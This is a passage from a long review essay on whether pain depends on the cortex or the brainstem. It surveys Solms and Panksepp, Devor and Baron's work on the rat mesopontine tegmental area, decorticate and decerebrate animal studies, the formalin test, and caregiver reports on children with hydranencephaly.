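Solms and Panksepp distinguish between having an experience and knowing that one is having it, using three terms from the psychologist Endel Tulving. Anoetic consciousness is raw experience without thought, which can be intense even if the animal doesn't know it is having it. Noetic consciousness adds perception and knowledge of the world. Autonoetic consciousness adds the ability to reflect on one's own experiences, including remembered and imagined ones. They assign anoetic consciousness to the upper brainstem, noetic consciousness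 to higher subcortical structures and the cortex along the midline, and autonoetic consciousness to the rest of the cortex. If they are right, silencing an emulated mouse's cortex would remove much of what it knows about its pain but would not stop the pain itself.

Solms and Panksepp's main evidence is that animals will work to get electrical stimulation at some sites deep in the brain and to avoid it at others. They treat this as a measure of how the stimulation feels. They list seven basic emotional systems: SEEKING, LUST, CARE, PLAY, RAGE, FEAR and PANIC/GRIEF. Pain is not one of them, so on their view an experimenter who blocked pain would still have at least three sources of distress to worry about.

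The stimulation results don't settle the matter, because most of the stimulated animals have a working cortex that also responds. Michel would add that an animal might learn to avoid something without consciously feeling it. Solms and Panksepp also argue that anyone who makes consciousness depend on the ability to report it must exclude all other animals, which they think makes no evolutionary sense. That argument would not persuade opponents such as LeDoux, who is unsure how much other animals feel.

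The distinction is still useful. People in a rage sometimes sincerely deny that they are angry, and people who react to threatening pictures they can't report seeing may likewise be afraid without noticing it. But a feeling that nobody can report, remember or reflect on is very hard to check for, so the distinction protects the theory by weakening the evidence against it.

Solms has since tried to explain what the brainstem does when it produces a feeling. In *The Hard Problem of Consciousness and the Free Energy Principle* he makes the level of consciousness a function of free energy, a quantity that rises as a system's inputs depart from what its internal model predicts. He links free energy to surprisal, which for an event of probability *p* is −log *p*, and surprisal to arousal. A burn is improbable, so it has high surprisal and rouses the mouse, while the familiar pressure of the floor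 doesn't. But an unexpected meal could be just as improbable, so surprisal alone doesn't explain why the burn is painful and the meal pleasant. People who use this framework usually reply that an animal's model predicts that it will stay fed and unharmed, which makes injury surprising in a way that food isn't. This may explain which events are bad for the mouse, but it doesn't explain why they feel bad.

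*When does consciousness arise* (2026) argues that feeling has a subcortical basis and applies this view to human development. The relevant structures mature early in gestation, so a fetus might have some primitive feeling in the third trimester, well before its cortex is mature.

### Devor and Baron on pain's simple message

Devor and Baron make a narrower argument, based on what distinguishes pain from senses such as vision. To see a snake in the grass, a brain has to do a lot of computation to pick out edges, group them into a shape and tell the shape from a stick. Nociceptors respond mainly to things that threaten tissue, so their signals need much less processing. In *Pain and the evolutionary origins of subjective experience*, Baron, Minert and Devor (2025) say that pain's message, "fight or flee", is already available at the first central synapse, where a nociceptor connects to a neuron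 in the dorsal horn of the spinal cord. They propose that consciousness began with pain, in subcortical circuits, and that the cortex started supplying those circuits with more elaborate information much later.

This supports the objection that Key's maps, layers and columns matter more for sorting pains than for making them unpleasant. But it shows only that pain could occur without the cortex's computing power, which leaves open whether pain needs the cortex for some other reason. The spinal cord also poses a problem for the argument. The first central synapse is there, so the isolated cord receives the message too, yet hardly anyone thinks it feels pain. Something else must turn the message into a feeling, and the message's simplicity doesn't show where that happens. The message is also not quite as complete as Baron and colleagues suggest. Whether to fight or flee depends on what is attacking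 and where the exits are, and a neuron in the dorsal horn has no information about either.

Devor and Baron therefore need separate evidence that the feeling arises in the brainstem. As evidence from humans, *Might pain be experienced in the brainstem* (2022) cites the near impossibility of causing pain by stimulating the cortex, the rarity of painful seizures, and the effects of cortical lesions. If the cortex produced pain the way it produces visual experience, activating it should hurt far more often.

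They published the fullest version of their view, "Brainstem Theory of Consciousness", in The Neuroscientist in August 2026. As Ralls describes it in *Where does consciousness begin?*, the cortex does the intensive processing, assesses whether what it has detected is good or bad for survival, and sends the result to the brainstem. A brainstem circuit compares this with whatever currently has the person's attention. If the new input matters more, the circuit marks that stream of cortical processing as conscious, and all other processing continues unattended. Pain bypasses the cortex because the nociceptive signal already indicates a threat. On this model, silencing an emulated mouse's cortex might remove nearly everything it could see and hear, leaving it with little except pain.

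The theory's weak point is the word "marks". Engineers build circuits that decide which signals get priority, but nobody knows how giving a signal priority would make it felt. In *Searching in the wrong place* (2022), an earlier commentary, Devor and his co-authors themselves called the brain's generator of consciousness "still-enigmatic". ETV Bharat's *Could Consciousness Begin Deep In The Brain?* (2026) likewise presents the new theory as a hypothesis that draws on existing findings, not as an established mechanism.

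### A small area that anaesthetises rats

Devor's other evidence comes from more than two decades of experiments on rats. Most anaesthetists assume that a general anaesthetic spreads through the bloodstream and acts directly on the cortex, causing unconsciousness, and on the spinal cord, preventing movement and responses to injury. Devor calls a version of this the "wet blanket" hypothesis. The alternative is that the drug acts on a few cells in one place, and these cells then shut down the cortex and spinal cord through their nerve fibres.

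Devor and Zalkind (2001) looked for such a place by injecting tiny amounts of the barbiturate pentobarbital into different parts of the rat brain (*Reversible analgesia, atonia, and loss of consciousness on bilateral intracerebral microinjection*). The Scientist reported that they had surveyed most of the brain below the cortex. At one site in the mesopontine tegmentum, where the midbrain meets the pons, the drug made the rats go limp. They stopped responding to painful stimuli and no longer turned over when placed on their backs. Their cortical activity showed slow waves like those of deep sleep. The effects later wore off. Devor and Zalkind described the site as a "switch", and it became known as the mesopontine tegmental anaesthesia area, or MPTA.

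Minert, Yatziv and Devor (2017), in *Location of the Mesopontine Neurons Responsible for Maintenance of Anesthetic Loss*, then looked for the cells responsible. Baron and Devor (2023), in *From molecule to oblivion*, review this work and map 17 effective injections in nine rats, each of 10 or 20 nanolitres on one side only. The drug was muscimol, which, like pentobarbital, acts on receptors for the inhibitory transmitter GABA. The area they mark measures about 1 by 1.5 by 2 millimetres, and even injections that missed it by less than a millimetre had no effect. They calculate that 10 nanolitres of pentobarbital reach no more than about 1,900 neurons.

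The drug could not have worked by spreading to the cortex and spinal cord. The rats were anesthetized within a minute or two, too fast for it to diffuse that far, and the same dose injected into a vein had no effect. Ralls reports that the group made 828 injections in 182 rats during its search. Other laboratories have reproduced the effect with barbiturates. One failed to reproduce it with propofol, although the injection did reduce responses to painful stimuli. Baron and Devor say they have no obvious explanation.

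Several results suggest that the drug does not work by turning off the MPTA, and that the MPTA is not what keeps a rat conscious. Rats stay conscious when a local anaesthetic temporarily blocks all electrical activity in the area, and when the area is destroyed. Injecting the drug on one side is enough to anaesthetise a rat, which would be odd if the drug worked by removing something that both sides supply. Baron and Devor infer that the drug silences local inhibitory cells, and that this frees a group of "effector" neurons to fire. These neurons then suppress the cortex through one set of fibres and the spinal cord through another. When the team used genetically engineered receptors to excite these neurons selectively, the rats became anaesthetised without any anaesthetic.

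Rats that have lost the MPTA sleep less and need an almost lethal intravenous dose of pentobarbital or propofol to lose consciousness. The dose of ketamine they need does not change, so there must be other ways to make a rat unconscious. Because destroying the area also affects ordinary sleep and fainting, *Loss-of-consciousness* (Ibraheem, Vaso and colleagues, 2025) traces the neurons that naturally supply it with GABA. Silencing the MPTA in an emulated mouse would be a mistake, because the mouse would probably sleep badly and be harder to anaesthetise.

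In rats, pentobarbital in the bloodstream produces continuous slow waves in the cortex. Avigdor and colleagues found in 2021 that an injection into the MPTA instead produces a pattern closer to a night's sleep, in which slow waves alternate with a fast rhythm that resembles REM sleep or wakefulness. In one rat that Baron and Devor illustrate, this alternation lasted about 50 minutes after a single injection on one side. They call it "paradoxical anesthesia" and think it shows that the MPTA engages the brain's natural sleep circuits.

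This makes it harder to say what the rats were experiencing. People often dream in REM sleep, when they are limp and respond to very little, so a limp rat with REM-like cortical activity might be dreaming too. Devor and Zalkind wrote only that their rats had "presumably" lost consciousness. The rats' failure to respond to a pinch is also ambiguous, because an injection into the MPTA inhibits the spinal neurons that send nociceptive signals to the thalamus. The rats may have felt no pain because they were unconscious, or because much of the signal never left the spinal cord.

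### Switch or source

Even if the rats were unconscious, the brainstem may only keep the cortex awake. *Towards a comparative science of emotion* describes the brainstem view as a distinctly minority position. It says most researchers regard upper brainstem activity as an enabling condition for consciousness, though the evidence does not rule out a larger role. The neuroscientist Christof Koch, whom Solms quotes, calls the deep brainstem nuclei "enablers" but "not content-providers".

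Someone who thinks pain needs the cortex can accept Baron and Devor's whole model of the rat experiments. In that model the effector neurons suppress the cortex, which would explain why the rats felt nothing, and Baron and Devor stress that the MPTA is not a "center of consciousness". The method was also more likely to find sites where a few cells control a great many others, because a droplet that reaches 1,900 neurons can only have a dramatic effect at such a site. If experience depended on millions of cells spread across the cortex, no single injection into the cortex would abolish it, and the survey would have had the same result.

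Larger lesions do cause coma. Devor and Baron, as cited by Ralls, report that this happens when the damage covers a region of about 3 by 4 millimetres centred on the MPTA, and that this region corresponds to the one where small strokes cause coma in people. But here too, the lost cells may only have kept the cortex awake.

One reply is that the brainstem does much more than energise the cortex. *Neuropsychology of Consciousness* calls the simpler view a fallacy, because several separate pathways run up from the brainstem and nearby structures, use different chemical transmitters and affect the cortex in different ways. Some of Penfield's contemporaries had held that simpler view, comparing the brainstem's arousal system to the janitors who heat a university's classrooms. The variety of pathways also makes Koch's division between enabling consciousness and providing its content look too simple.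 Still, the system may only enable consciousness, even if it does so by adjusting the cortex in several ways.

Solms replies that feelings are content. If the upper brainstem generates fear or pain, it supplies the part of experience that matters most to the animal, and only the details of what is frightening or painful come from elsewhere. This would answer Koch if the brainstem did generate those feelings, but they disagree about whether it does.

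Coppola looks beyond imaging to the effects of stimulation and damage to find out which parts of the brain could be sufficient for experience. Across 1,537 stimulations of the cortex in 67 patients, experience rarely changed when surgeons stimulated the prefrontal or posterior medial cortex, two regions prominent in cortical theories. Stimulation below the cortex has produced much more extreme effects, including sudden severe depression in one patient. Likewise, damage to the frontal, parietal or temporal lobes alters experience without abolishing it, while small lesions in the pons and midbrain can cause coma. In one study, cortical lesions predicted loss of consciousness only to the extent that they were connected to the upper rear part of the brainstem.

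Medical textbooks list widespread destruction of the cortex as a cause of coma. Coppola traced the cases behind this claim and found that they mostly involved poisoning or metabolic failure, which could have damaged deeper structures too. Merker makes a similar point about people in a vegetative state after massive cortical damage, which also disrupts the brainstem circuits that normally receive cortical input, as it did in Sprague's cats.

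These points are reasonable, but if losing cortex may have its effects by disrupting the brainstem, the other side can argue that losing brainstem may have its effects by disrupting the cortex. Coppola recognises that subcortical damage may abolish experience either because the cortex can no longer work or because the subcortex was producing the experience itself. As long as the two are connected, stimulating or damaging one will disturb the other, so no amount of this kind of evidence can show which explanation is right.

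For this reason Coppola gives most weight to evidence from animals and children with little or no cortex. He concludes that the subcortex, with a body and an environment, is enough for behaviour that suggests basic experience, and tentatively infers that it is also enough for the experience itself. The inference depends on treating behaviour as evidence of feeling, as doctors do when they assess patients who cannot speak. He grants that a rat without a cortex could in principle behave as it does and feel nothing.

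## What animals without a cortex do when hurt

Physiologists have been removing the cortex from animals for well over a century. Some operations removed only the cortex, others removed nearly everything above the thalamus, and others removed the whole forebrain. A rat with no forebrain still licks a sore paw, but learning to avoid whatever hurt it seems to require at least some of the forebrain.

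In rats, "decorticate" usually means that a surgeon removed the neocortex, the six-layered sheet that makes up most of the mammalian cortex. Older and simpler cortex, such as the hippocampus, often remains. Hardly anyone who thinks pain needs a cortex has proposed the hippocampus as a source of pain, although they could argue that the remaining cortex produces any pain these rats feel.

### Rats and cats that lost only the cortex

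Merker, relying mainly on work by Ian Whishaw, reports that a casual observer wouldn't notice that a caged rat had no cortex, although an expert could tell from its posture and movements. After recovering from surgery, these decorticate rats climb, swim, groom, play and defend themselves. They mate with normal partners, though they leave out some steps and perform others badly, and females that lost their cortex as newborns can raise pups to maturity. Decorticate rats do as well as intact rats on several learning tests. Cats that lost their cortex in infancy move about purposefully and can use a visual cue to choose the correct arm of a maze.

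*Affect before diagnosis* (White, 2026) describes a class exercise that Panksepp ran with decorticate rats. Sixteen graduate students each watched a pair of rats for half an hour. In each pair, one rat had lost its cortex at three days old and the other had been through a sham operation. Twelve students chose the wrong rat when asked which one lacked a cortex, mostly because the decorticate rat seemed livelier and more curious.

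White takes this as evidence that the cortex restrains feelings that arise below it, but an exercise with 16 students is weak support for that conclusion. If they had all been guessing, 12 or more would have been wrong in about 4% of such exercises. That figure assumes independent guesses, which they were not if any students watched the same pair. The exercise does support Merker's point that decorticate rats can pass for normal, but it shows little about pain because nobody hurt the rats.

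Early surgery is probably not the reason decorticate rats do so well. A three-day-old brain can reorganise after an injury in ways that an adult brain can't, but in 1981 Bryan Kolb and Whishaw compared rats decorticated in infancy with rats decorticated as adults and found similar losses in both groups.

Their study also tested how the rats responded to a painful shock. A rat that gets a shock from an object in its cage normally avoids the object and buries it in bedding. The decorticate rats quickly learned to avoid it but did not bury it, perhaps because they had lost the motor skills that burying takes. An emulated mouse with a silenced cortex would probably learn to avoid a hot plate too, so avoidance wouldn't show that the silencing had failed. The experimenter also couldn't assume that the silencing had worked because the mouse had become clumsier.

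### Rage without a cortex

The German physiologist Friedrich Goltz removed the cortex of adult dogs in several operations, and in 1892 he described three of these dogs. The longest-lived survived for 18 months. It walked, slept and woke, and ate when food touched its muzzle, but it did not seem to recognise anyone. If someone pinched its skin, it growled and snapped clumsily towards the hand. People who studied the dog saw a good deal of anger but no sign of pleasure. The surgery had also damaged structures beneath the cortex, so the dog had less of its brain left than if only the cortex had been removed.

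In the 1920s Walter Cannon and Sydney Britton removed the cortex from anaesthetised cats. Soon after the anaesthetic wore off, the cats lashed their tails, arched their backs, clawed and tried to bite. Their hair stood on end and their hearts raced. Cannon and Britton called this "sham rage" because they assumed that a cat without a cortex felt nothing, which is the point in dispute.

Philip Bard, who worked with Cannon, tested how much of the brain the rage required. In experiments published in 1928, he cut away successive parts of the forebrain in adult cats and watched each animal for a few hours. Even light handling could set off the rage. It survived the removal of everything in front of the hypothalamus but disappeared when he also removed the back part of the hypothalamus. Cats with a cut below that level could still hiss or strike out, but they needed much stronger provocation and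 rarely showed the full pattern of rage.

Merker cites a similar result from electrical stimulation. When researchers stimulate different parts of an intact animal's brain, they get the most complete and natural-looking defensive behaviour from the midbrain and the region containing the thalamus and hypothalamus. Stimulating higher or lower sites tends to produce only fragments of this behaviour.

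The behaviour of a "decorticate" cat depends on which parts of the forebrain the surgeon removed, because some parts restrain rage and others promote it. In 1948, Bard and Vernon Mountcastle removed only the neocortex, sparing the amygdala and the older cortex near the midline. These cats became unusually placid and were hard to provoke even with painful stimuli. When the surgeons then removed some of the older structures, the cats became ferocious. These results complicate White's use of Bard's earlier cats as proof that emotion "runs harder without a brake".

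Bard established that the hypothalamus can organise a full emotional response to a minor irritation with no cortex above it. This doesn't establish that the cats were angry. Their attacks were badly aimed and usually stopped soon after the handling did, whereas an angry cat stays angry for a while. But their whole bodies were in the state that accompanies rage in an intact cat, and an animal that has just lost much of its brain can be expected to aim badly. If feelings arise below the cortex, an experimenter who silenced a mouse's cortex to spare it distress might leave it furious without provocation.

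### Learning with little above the thalamus

Joseph Huston and Alexander Borbély removed still more tissue. The rats in *The thalamic rat* (1974) had lost the cortex and nearly all the rest of the forebrain above the thalamus, including most of the amygdala and the striatum, a structure that helps animals select and learn actions. The thalamus and hypothalamus remained. When a rat made a particular small movement, such as raising its head, Huston and Borbély electrically stimulated its hypothalamus at a site where intact rats will work for stimulation. The rats began to make that movement more often.

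Solms and Panksepp's stimulation evidence came mostly from animals with a working cortex, which the rats in this experiment lacked. Michel's objection still applies, because the rats might have learned without feeling anything. The experiment also involved reward rather than pain, and the electrode delivered the reward directly, so the rats never had to recognise anything in their surroundings as good or bad.

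### Rats with no forebrain

A decerebrate rat can no longer feed itself or control its body temperature properly, but with tube feeding and a warm cage it can live for days or weeks. J. W. Woods described such "chronic decerebrate" rats in 1964. Woods's rats and others studied since can right themselves, walk, climb and groom. They struggle when someone inserts a feeding tube. After an injection they may squeal, try to bite the syringe and lick the spot where the needle went in.

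Clifford Woolf (1984) studied how injury changes the withdrawal reflex in decerebrate rats. Decerebration let him work without an anaesthetic, which would have dampened the reflex. After he burned part of a rat's foot, the reflex stayed more excitable for a long time, so weaker stimuli could trigger it. In people, a similar change in the spinal cord makes the skin around a wound tender. Decerebrate rats therefore have one of the main mechanisms behind tenderness, whether or not they feel it.

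In 2007 Merker cited Woods's study as evidence about rodents without a cortex. Key and colleagues point out that he later described rats he had relied on as mesencephalic, meaning that they had no brain left above the midbrain, and concluded from them that the midbrain is enough for consciousness. Mesencephalic rats can't do everything that decorticate rats do. If they could, the correction would strengthen his theory, because the same abilities would need even less brain.

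Decerebrate rats differ most clearly from intact rats in learning. In 1978 Harvey Grill and Ralph Norgren dripped flavoured fluids into the mouths of chronic decerebrate rats. The rats licked and swallowed sweet fluid and gaped at bitter fluid, as intact rats do, and they rejected more of the sweet fluid after being fed. Grill and Norgren then made the rats ill after they had tasted something sweet. An intact rat would gape at that taste the next time, but the decerebrate rats kept swallowing it. The brainstem alone can produce a convincing expression of disgust, but it apparently could not learn from the illness to reject the taste.

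Some reactions don't even need a brain. Key and colleagues describe how the nineteenth-century physiologist Eduard Pflüger watched decapitated frogs make "restless" movements and tuck away a foot that he had pulled. He concluded that the spinal cord could feel discomfort. Hardly anyone agrees with him now, given what people with severed spinal cords report. Anyone who treats a decerebrate rat's squealing as evidence of pain has to explain why the frog's movements aren't evidence too.

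### The formalin test

Formalin, a solution of formaldehyde, has been the main tool for investigating longer-lasting pain in rats without a forebrain. David Dubuisson and Stephen Dennis introduced the test in *The formalin test* (1977). They injected a dilute dose under the skin of a rat's or cat's forepaw and then rated the animal's behavior, from putting less weight on the paw to lifting, licking or biting it. They thought the test improved on older ones because the animal needs little or no restraint and the irritation continues for some time instead of ending when the animal pulls away. In rats the response typically lasts about an hour, with a brief early phase, a lull and a much longer late phase.

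Many pain researchers have regarded the formalin test as closer to human pain than the usual reflex tests (Detweiler, Rohde and Basbaum, 1995, *The development of opioid tolerance in the formalin test in the rat*). In rats with a severed spinal cord, the early flinching is weaker and the late phase disappears, so the full response needs more than the spinal cord.

The behavioural response to formalin does not need the forebrain. *Neural mechanisms of pain and opioid analgesia in the formalin test* (1992), a McGill University thesis, describes cutting the nervous system at successive levels and concludes that the brainstem can produce the whole response. In the same year, Matthies and Franklin reported that morphine does not reduce this response in decerebrate rats as it does in intact ones. Key's argument from morphine is based on this result.

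The result creates a problem for Key's conclusion that morphine relieves a pain in the forebrain. In an intact rat, morphine stops the licking or greatly reduces it. If morphine did nothing except abolish a feeling in the forebrain, the rat should keep licking, because the brainstem would still receive the same signals from the paw and can generate the licking by itself, even under morphine. So either morphine makes the forebrain suppress the brainstem's response, or the forebrain was already suppressing that response and driving the licking itself. In both cases the forebrain controls the brainstem's output, as the earlier objection to Key supposed.

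In *Morphine analgesia in the formalin test* (1994), Manning, Morgan and Franklin looked for where morphine acts by injecting the same small dose (5 nanomoles) into both sides of the brain at many sites in the midbrain and forebrain of intact rats. It worked best in the back of the hypothalamus, the periaqueductal grey and the ventral tegmental area, a midbrain region whose dopamine neurons are important for motivation. It also worked in the nucleus accumbens, which receives many of those dopamine fibres, and at a few other sites. It had no effect in the thalamus.

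Some of these effects might have come from impaired movement. Rats given morphine in the periaqueductal grey or nucleus accumbens moved less and became cataleptic, holding odd postures, and may have licked less for that reason. Impaired movement can't explain the effect in the hypothalamus or ventral tegmental area, where morphine made the rats more active.

All the effective sites Manning and colleagues list lie below the cortex. One of the strongest, the posterior hypothalamus, is also the region Bard's cats needed for a full display of rage. Decortication leaves this region in place, while decerebration removes it or at least stops it from influencing the brainstem. Morphine may therefore lose its effect after decerebration because the hypothalamus is lost. The cortical injections Key cites suggest that the cortex contributes too, but decerebration affects both regions, so it can't show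 which one matters.

The result for the periaqueductal grey is harder to explain. It is in the midbrain, so a decerebrate rat should keep most of it, and morphine acting there might be expected to work as usual. Perhaps morphine's effect on the response to formalin depends on a loop through the forebrain, or perhaps some of the cuts damaged the periaqueductal grey. Either way, the test can separate the brainstem's ability to produce pain behaviour from the forebrain's ability to regulate it, but it can't show which of them produces pain.

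### Where an anaesthetic stops movement

Inhaled anaesthetics give a different pattern. Anaesthetists measure their strength by minimum alveolar concentration, or MAC, the concentration in the lungs at which half of patients or animals stop moving in response to a painful stimulus such as an incision. Many people had assumed that these drugs prevent movement by making the patient unconscious, in which case removing the forebrain should change the MAC.

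In *Anesthetic potency (MAC) is independent of forebrain structures in the rat*, Rampil, Mason and Singh (1993) tested whether removing a rat's forebrain changes its MAC, the concentration of anaesthetic needed to stop it moving when hurt. They opened the skulls of 14 anaesthetised rats and measured each rat's MAC by clamping its tail at different concentrations of isoflurane. They then sucked out the forebrain of seven of the rats, cutting just in front of the superior colliculus, and repeated the measurements for up to 11 hours. These seven had needed 1.26% isoflurane on average before the operation, and the others needed 1.30%. Removing the forebrain made no detectable difference to the dose. Seven rats per group is too few to rule out a small effect, but the results clearly rule out a large one.

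In the same year, Antognini and Schwartz reached a similar conclusion by rerouting the circulation of goats so that isoflurane went mainly to the brain. The concentration needed to stop the goats from moving rose from 1.2% to 2.9%, and it fell back when they restored the normal circulation. Anaesthetic in the brain at the usual concentration was therefore not enough to keep the goats still when little of it reached the spinal cord. In 1994 Rampil reported that cutting the spinal cord in rats did not change the MAC either, which suggests that isoflurane blocks movement in the cord itself.

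This is hard to reconcile with Devor's view that anaesthetics immobilise an animal by acting on a small area in the brainstem, though his injections used barbiturates and related drugs, and different drugs may work differently. Movement is also an unreliable sign of consciousness, and so of pain. Patients usually lose awareness at a lower concentration of isoflurane than the one that stops them moving, so a patient who jerks at an incision may feel nothing. Key and colleagues cite an old observation that adults under ether still show many of the reflexes that people read as signs of pain. A paralysed patient, on the other hand, may be conscious and in pain but unable to move. Making an emulated mouse go limp by altering its spinal cord might therefore not reduce any pain it feels.

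### Licking, escape and avoidance

Charles Vierck, a pain researcher at the University of Florida, criticised his field for relying on reflexes. Standard tests measured how quickly a rat flicked its tail away from heat or pulled back a paw. Vierck objected that an animal with no forebrain can do both, so neither can measure the pain that patients complain about. He made the same objection to behaviour that looks more deliberate, including licking, guarding an injured limb and vocalising, because decerebrate animals do these things too.

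Vierck preferred tests in which the animal has to learn how to escape. In one test, a rat on a hot floor can move to a cooler platform, but the platform is brightly lit, which rats dislike. The rat can't find the platform by inborn reflex, and it has to put up with the light to escape the heat. Vierck and his colleagues found in 2002 that a low dose of morphine reduced rats' escape from heat but made licking and guarding more frequent. If licking and escape both measured the same pain, the drug could not have changed them in opposite directions.

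In *The affective component of pain in rodents*, Johansen, Fields and Manning (2001) injected rats with formalin in a particular compartment and later measured how much the rats had learned to avoid that compartment. The researchers took this avoidance to directly reflect how unpleasant the pain was, and used it to study what the anterior cingulate cortex contributes.

*Sustained pain-related depression of behavior* measured pain by the loss of interest in reward that often comes with it. Intact rats worked for rewarding brain stimulation before and after an injection into the paw. Formalin made them work less, for up to 14 days, and morphine reversed this at doses that had no significant effect on uninjured rats. A second irritant, Freund's adjuvant, caused similar swelling and sensitivity to touch but reduced the rats' work only slightly and briefly. A researcher who tested only withdrawal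 would have rated the two injuries as about equally painful.

Learned behaviour is better evidence of pain than a reflex, but it isn't decisive. In the late 1990s James Grau and colleagues showed that a rat's spinal cord can learn even when it is cut off from the brain. They shocked a leg whenever it hung down, and the rats gradually came to hold it up. Rats that got the same shocks regardless of the leg's position did not. If a spinal cord can learn to avoid shocks, such learning isn't enough to show that an animal feels them.

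More flexible behaviour would be harder to dismiss, because a spinal cord can't learn which end of a cage is dangerous or weigh a burnt foot against a bright light. Defenders of the cortical view can still reply, as Michel does, that people do some surprisingly complex things unconsciously. But this reply also weakens the animal evidence for their own view, as Key and colleagues partly acknowledge in their history of the subject. Early physiologists located feeling in the cerebral hemispheres because animals that lost them stopped doing certain things. If behaviour doesn't show what an animal feels, then losing that behaviour doesn't show that the animal has stopped feeling, and the experiments support the cortical view no more than its rival. Key and colleagues think reports from human patients rescue the argument, so the case has to rest on evidence from people.

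### Two kinds of animal in one argument

Decorticate and decerebrate animals differ a great deal, but people on both sides of the debate treat them as interchangeable. Merker did so with Woods's rats, and Key did so in his argument from morphine.

| Response to something harmful | Spinal cord alone | Decerebrate | Decorticate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulling a limb away | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Late phase of the formalin response | No | Yes | Expected, since the brainstem suffices |
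| Squealing and biting | No | Yes | Yes |
| Full rage at light handling | No | Fragments, with strong provocation | Yes in some cats, but not after loss of the neocortex alone |
| Learning to keep away from an object that gave a shock | No | No good evidence | Yes |

The bottom rows matter most because they cover the behaviour that reflexes explain least well. Decorticate rats appear to mind being hurt, and they change their behaviour as a result. Decerebrate rats react vigorously when hurt, but they show little sign that the injury affects their later choices.

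This fits Merker's original theory and Solms and Panksepp's theory, both of which give the hypothalamus a role in feeling. It fits less well with Devor and Baron's theory, which implies that a decerebrate rat can suffer. They could answer that the rat suffers but has lost the structures needed to remember where the pain came from. People with severe amnesia also feel pain that they later can't recall. That answer may be correct, but the rat's behavior could then provide very little evidence for or against it.

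Most experiments on decorticate animals did not test for pain stringently, and better evidence could be obtained. Huston and Borbély showed that rats with almost nothing above the thalamus will work for hypothalamic stimulation, and formalin makes intact rats work less for stimulation until they get morphine. A researcher could train a decorticate rat to work for stimulation and then inject formalin into its paw. If the rat worked less for days and morphine reversed the decline, neither a withdrawal reflex nor clumsiness would explain the change. If the rat licked its paw but kept working as much as before, the licking would look much more like nociception without pain.

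## Whether children born without most of their cortex feel pain

Children with hydranencephaly are the closest human counterparts of rats whose cortex has been removed. They lost most of their cerebral hemispheres before birth, and fluid fills the space. Nearly all of them cry, and their families are sure that they feel pain. Very few learn to use any words, so the evidence comes from their behavior and from their caregivers' reports.

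### What hydranencephaly destroys and spares

Hydranencephaly usually results from a blockage of both internal carotid arteries, typically in the second trimester of pregnancy. These arteries supply the front and upper parts of the brain. The tissue dies, the body reabsorbs it, and cerebrospinal fluid takes its place inside a skull of normal shape. A light held near such a child's head makes the skull glow, according to Scientific American. *Hydranencephaly in a Newborn* reports that fewer than one newborn in 10,000 has the condition.

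The arteries at the back of the brain usually stay open, so the brainstem and cerebellum tend to survive. Pavone, Praticò and colleagues (2014), in *Hydranencephaly*, describe hemispheres that are completely or almost completely absent and a midbrain that is usually intact. The thalamus often survives too, but *A rare variation of hydranencephaly* reports a fetus that lacked the thalami and the basal ganglia, a group of deep forebrain structures that help to select actions.

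Some cortex often remains as well. Merker lists the underside of the occipital lobe, the base of the temporal lobe, and strips along the midline that can reach into the frontal lobe. The strips matter for pain because the anterior cingulate cortex, one of the cortical pain areas, lies on the midline. A surviving patch may not work, though. It may have lost its connections to the thalamus, and pathologists have sometimes found scarring in such patches at autopsy.

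People often confuse hydranencephaly with hydrocephalus, in which excess fluid squashes the cortex without necessarily destroying it. Some people with hydrocephalus live ordinary lives, but they are poor evidence about life without a cortex because, as Key and colleagues point out, careful measurement often shows that much of their cortex is still there. Writers sometimes cite them anyway as proof that nobody needs a cortex.

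Many children with hydranencephaly die in their first year, but Science News' *Consciousness in the Raw* reports that some live for 20 years or more if they get medication and shunts to drain the fluid. *Consciousness without cortex* (Aleman and Merker, 2014) plots the survival of 357 people with the diagnosis, using records from a family support group that Barb Aleman founded. A small and fairly constant fraction died at each age, and the oldest person was 35. Parents whose baby died within days had less reason to join the group, so the curve probably makes long survival look more common than it is.

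### Shewmon's four children and Merker's five families

In 1994 an American medical task force gave hydranencephaly as an example of the vegetative state, in which a person is awake but unaware. The neurologist Alan Shewmon and his colleagues Holmes and Byrne disagreed in *Consciousness in congenitally decorticate children* (1999), which describes four children born with little or no cortex. They judged all four to be conscious. The children could tell familiar people from strangers and reacted to events with appropriate emotions. In the subtitle, the researchers call the usual diagnosis of a vegetative state a "self-fulfilling prophecy", because a child whom doctors consider unaware may get too little stimulation to develop.

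Shewmon and his colleagues saw the children at home, and as of 2014 theirs was the only published neurological assessment of this kind. Four cases can't show what is typical, and other doctors have described children who seem much less aware. McAbee (2000) reports a child whose thalamus, brainstem and cerebellum looked intact on scans, but who showed "no definite awareness of the environment" at five and a half. Poor stimulation could explain some of these differences, and so could brainstem damage that scans don't show.

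Merker joined an online group for families of these children in 2003 and read more than 26,000 of their messages. In October 2004 he spent a week at Disney World with five families, whose children were between ten months and five years old. The children smiled and laughed at things they liked, and arched their backs, fussed or cried at things they didn't. When an adult they knew gradually built up a game, a child could go from smiling to giggling to great excitement. A few of the children could make a noise by kicking trinkets that hung from a frame.

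Key and colleagues object that Merker recorded only "impressions" of the five children. He didn't analyse scans of their brains or test their senses quantitatively, so nobody can say how much cortex the liveliest of them had, which is a serious gap. His account is also mostly about pleasure and sociability. The survey he later published with Aleman is the best source on pain.

### What 108 caregivers reported

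The survey ran online from March 2006 to May 2007, and 108 primary caregivers took part. Aleman recruited them through the support group's mailing list and a related website, which together reached about 200 families, mostly in the United States. Most of the 408 questions were practical questions about health and equipment. Aleman and Merker analysed the 106 that had some bearing on whether the child was conscious.

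| Question about the child | Number who answered | Yes |
|---|---|---|
| Feels pain | 92 | 96% |
| Cries | 99 | 91% |
| Smiles | 95 | 89% |
| Shows fear or dislike | 93 | 67% |
| Is comforted more by one person than another | 96 | 89% |
| Turns head towards sound | 96 | 86% |
| Reaches for objects | 90 | 26% |
| Shows awareness of own body | 90 | 24% |
| Has ever turned to, touched or rubbed a part that hurt | 90 | 9% |

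Eighty-five caregivers described how their child showed pain. Seventy mentioned crying, from whimpering to screaming. A few mentioned stiffening, grimacing or flinching, and four said pain could set off a seizure.

The 96% figure shows that nearly all of these children react to being hurt in a way that the people who know them best take for pain. But caregivers can't observe the feeling itself. They had mostly seen crying, so the figure is only as reliable as the inference from crying to pain.

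### Why so few children touch what hurts

Only about eight of the 90 caregivers had ever seen the child they cared for turn to, touch or rub a part of the body that hurt. Someone who thinks pain needs a cortex might take this as a sign of nociception without pain, because injury makes the child cry but the child doesn't behave as if a particular part of the body hurts.

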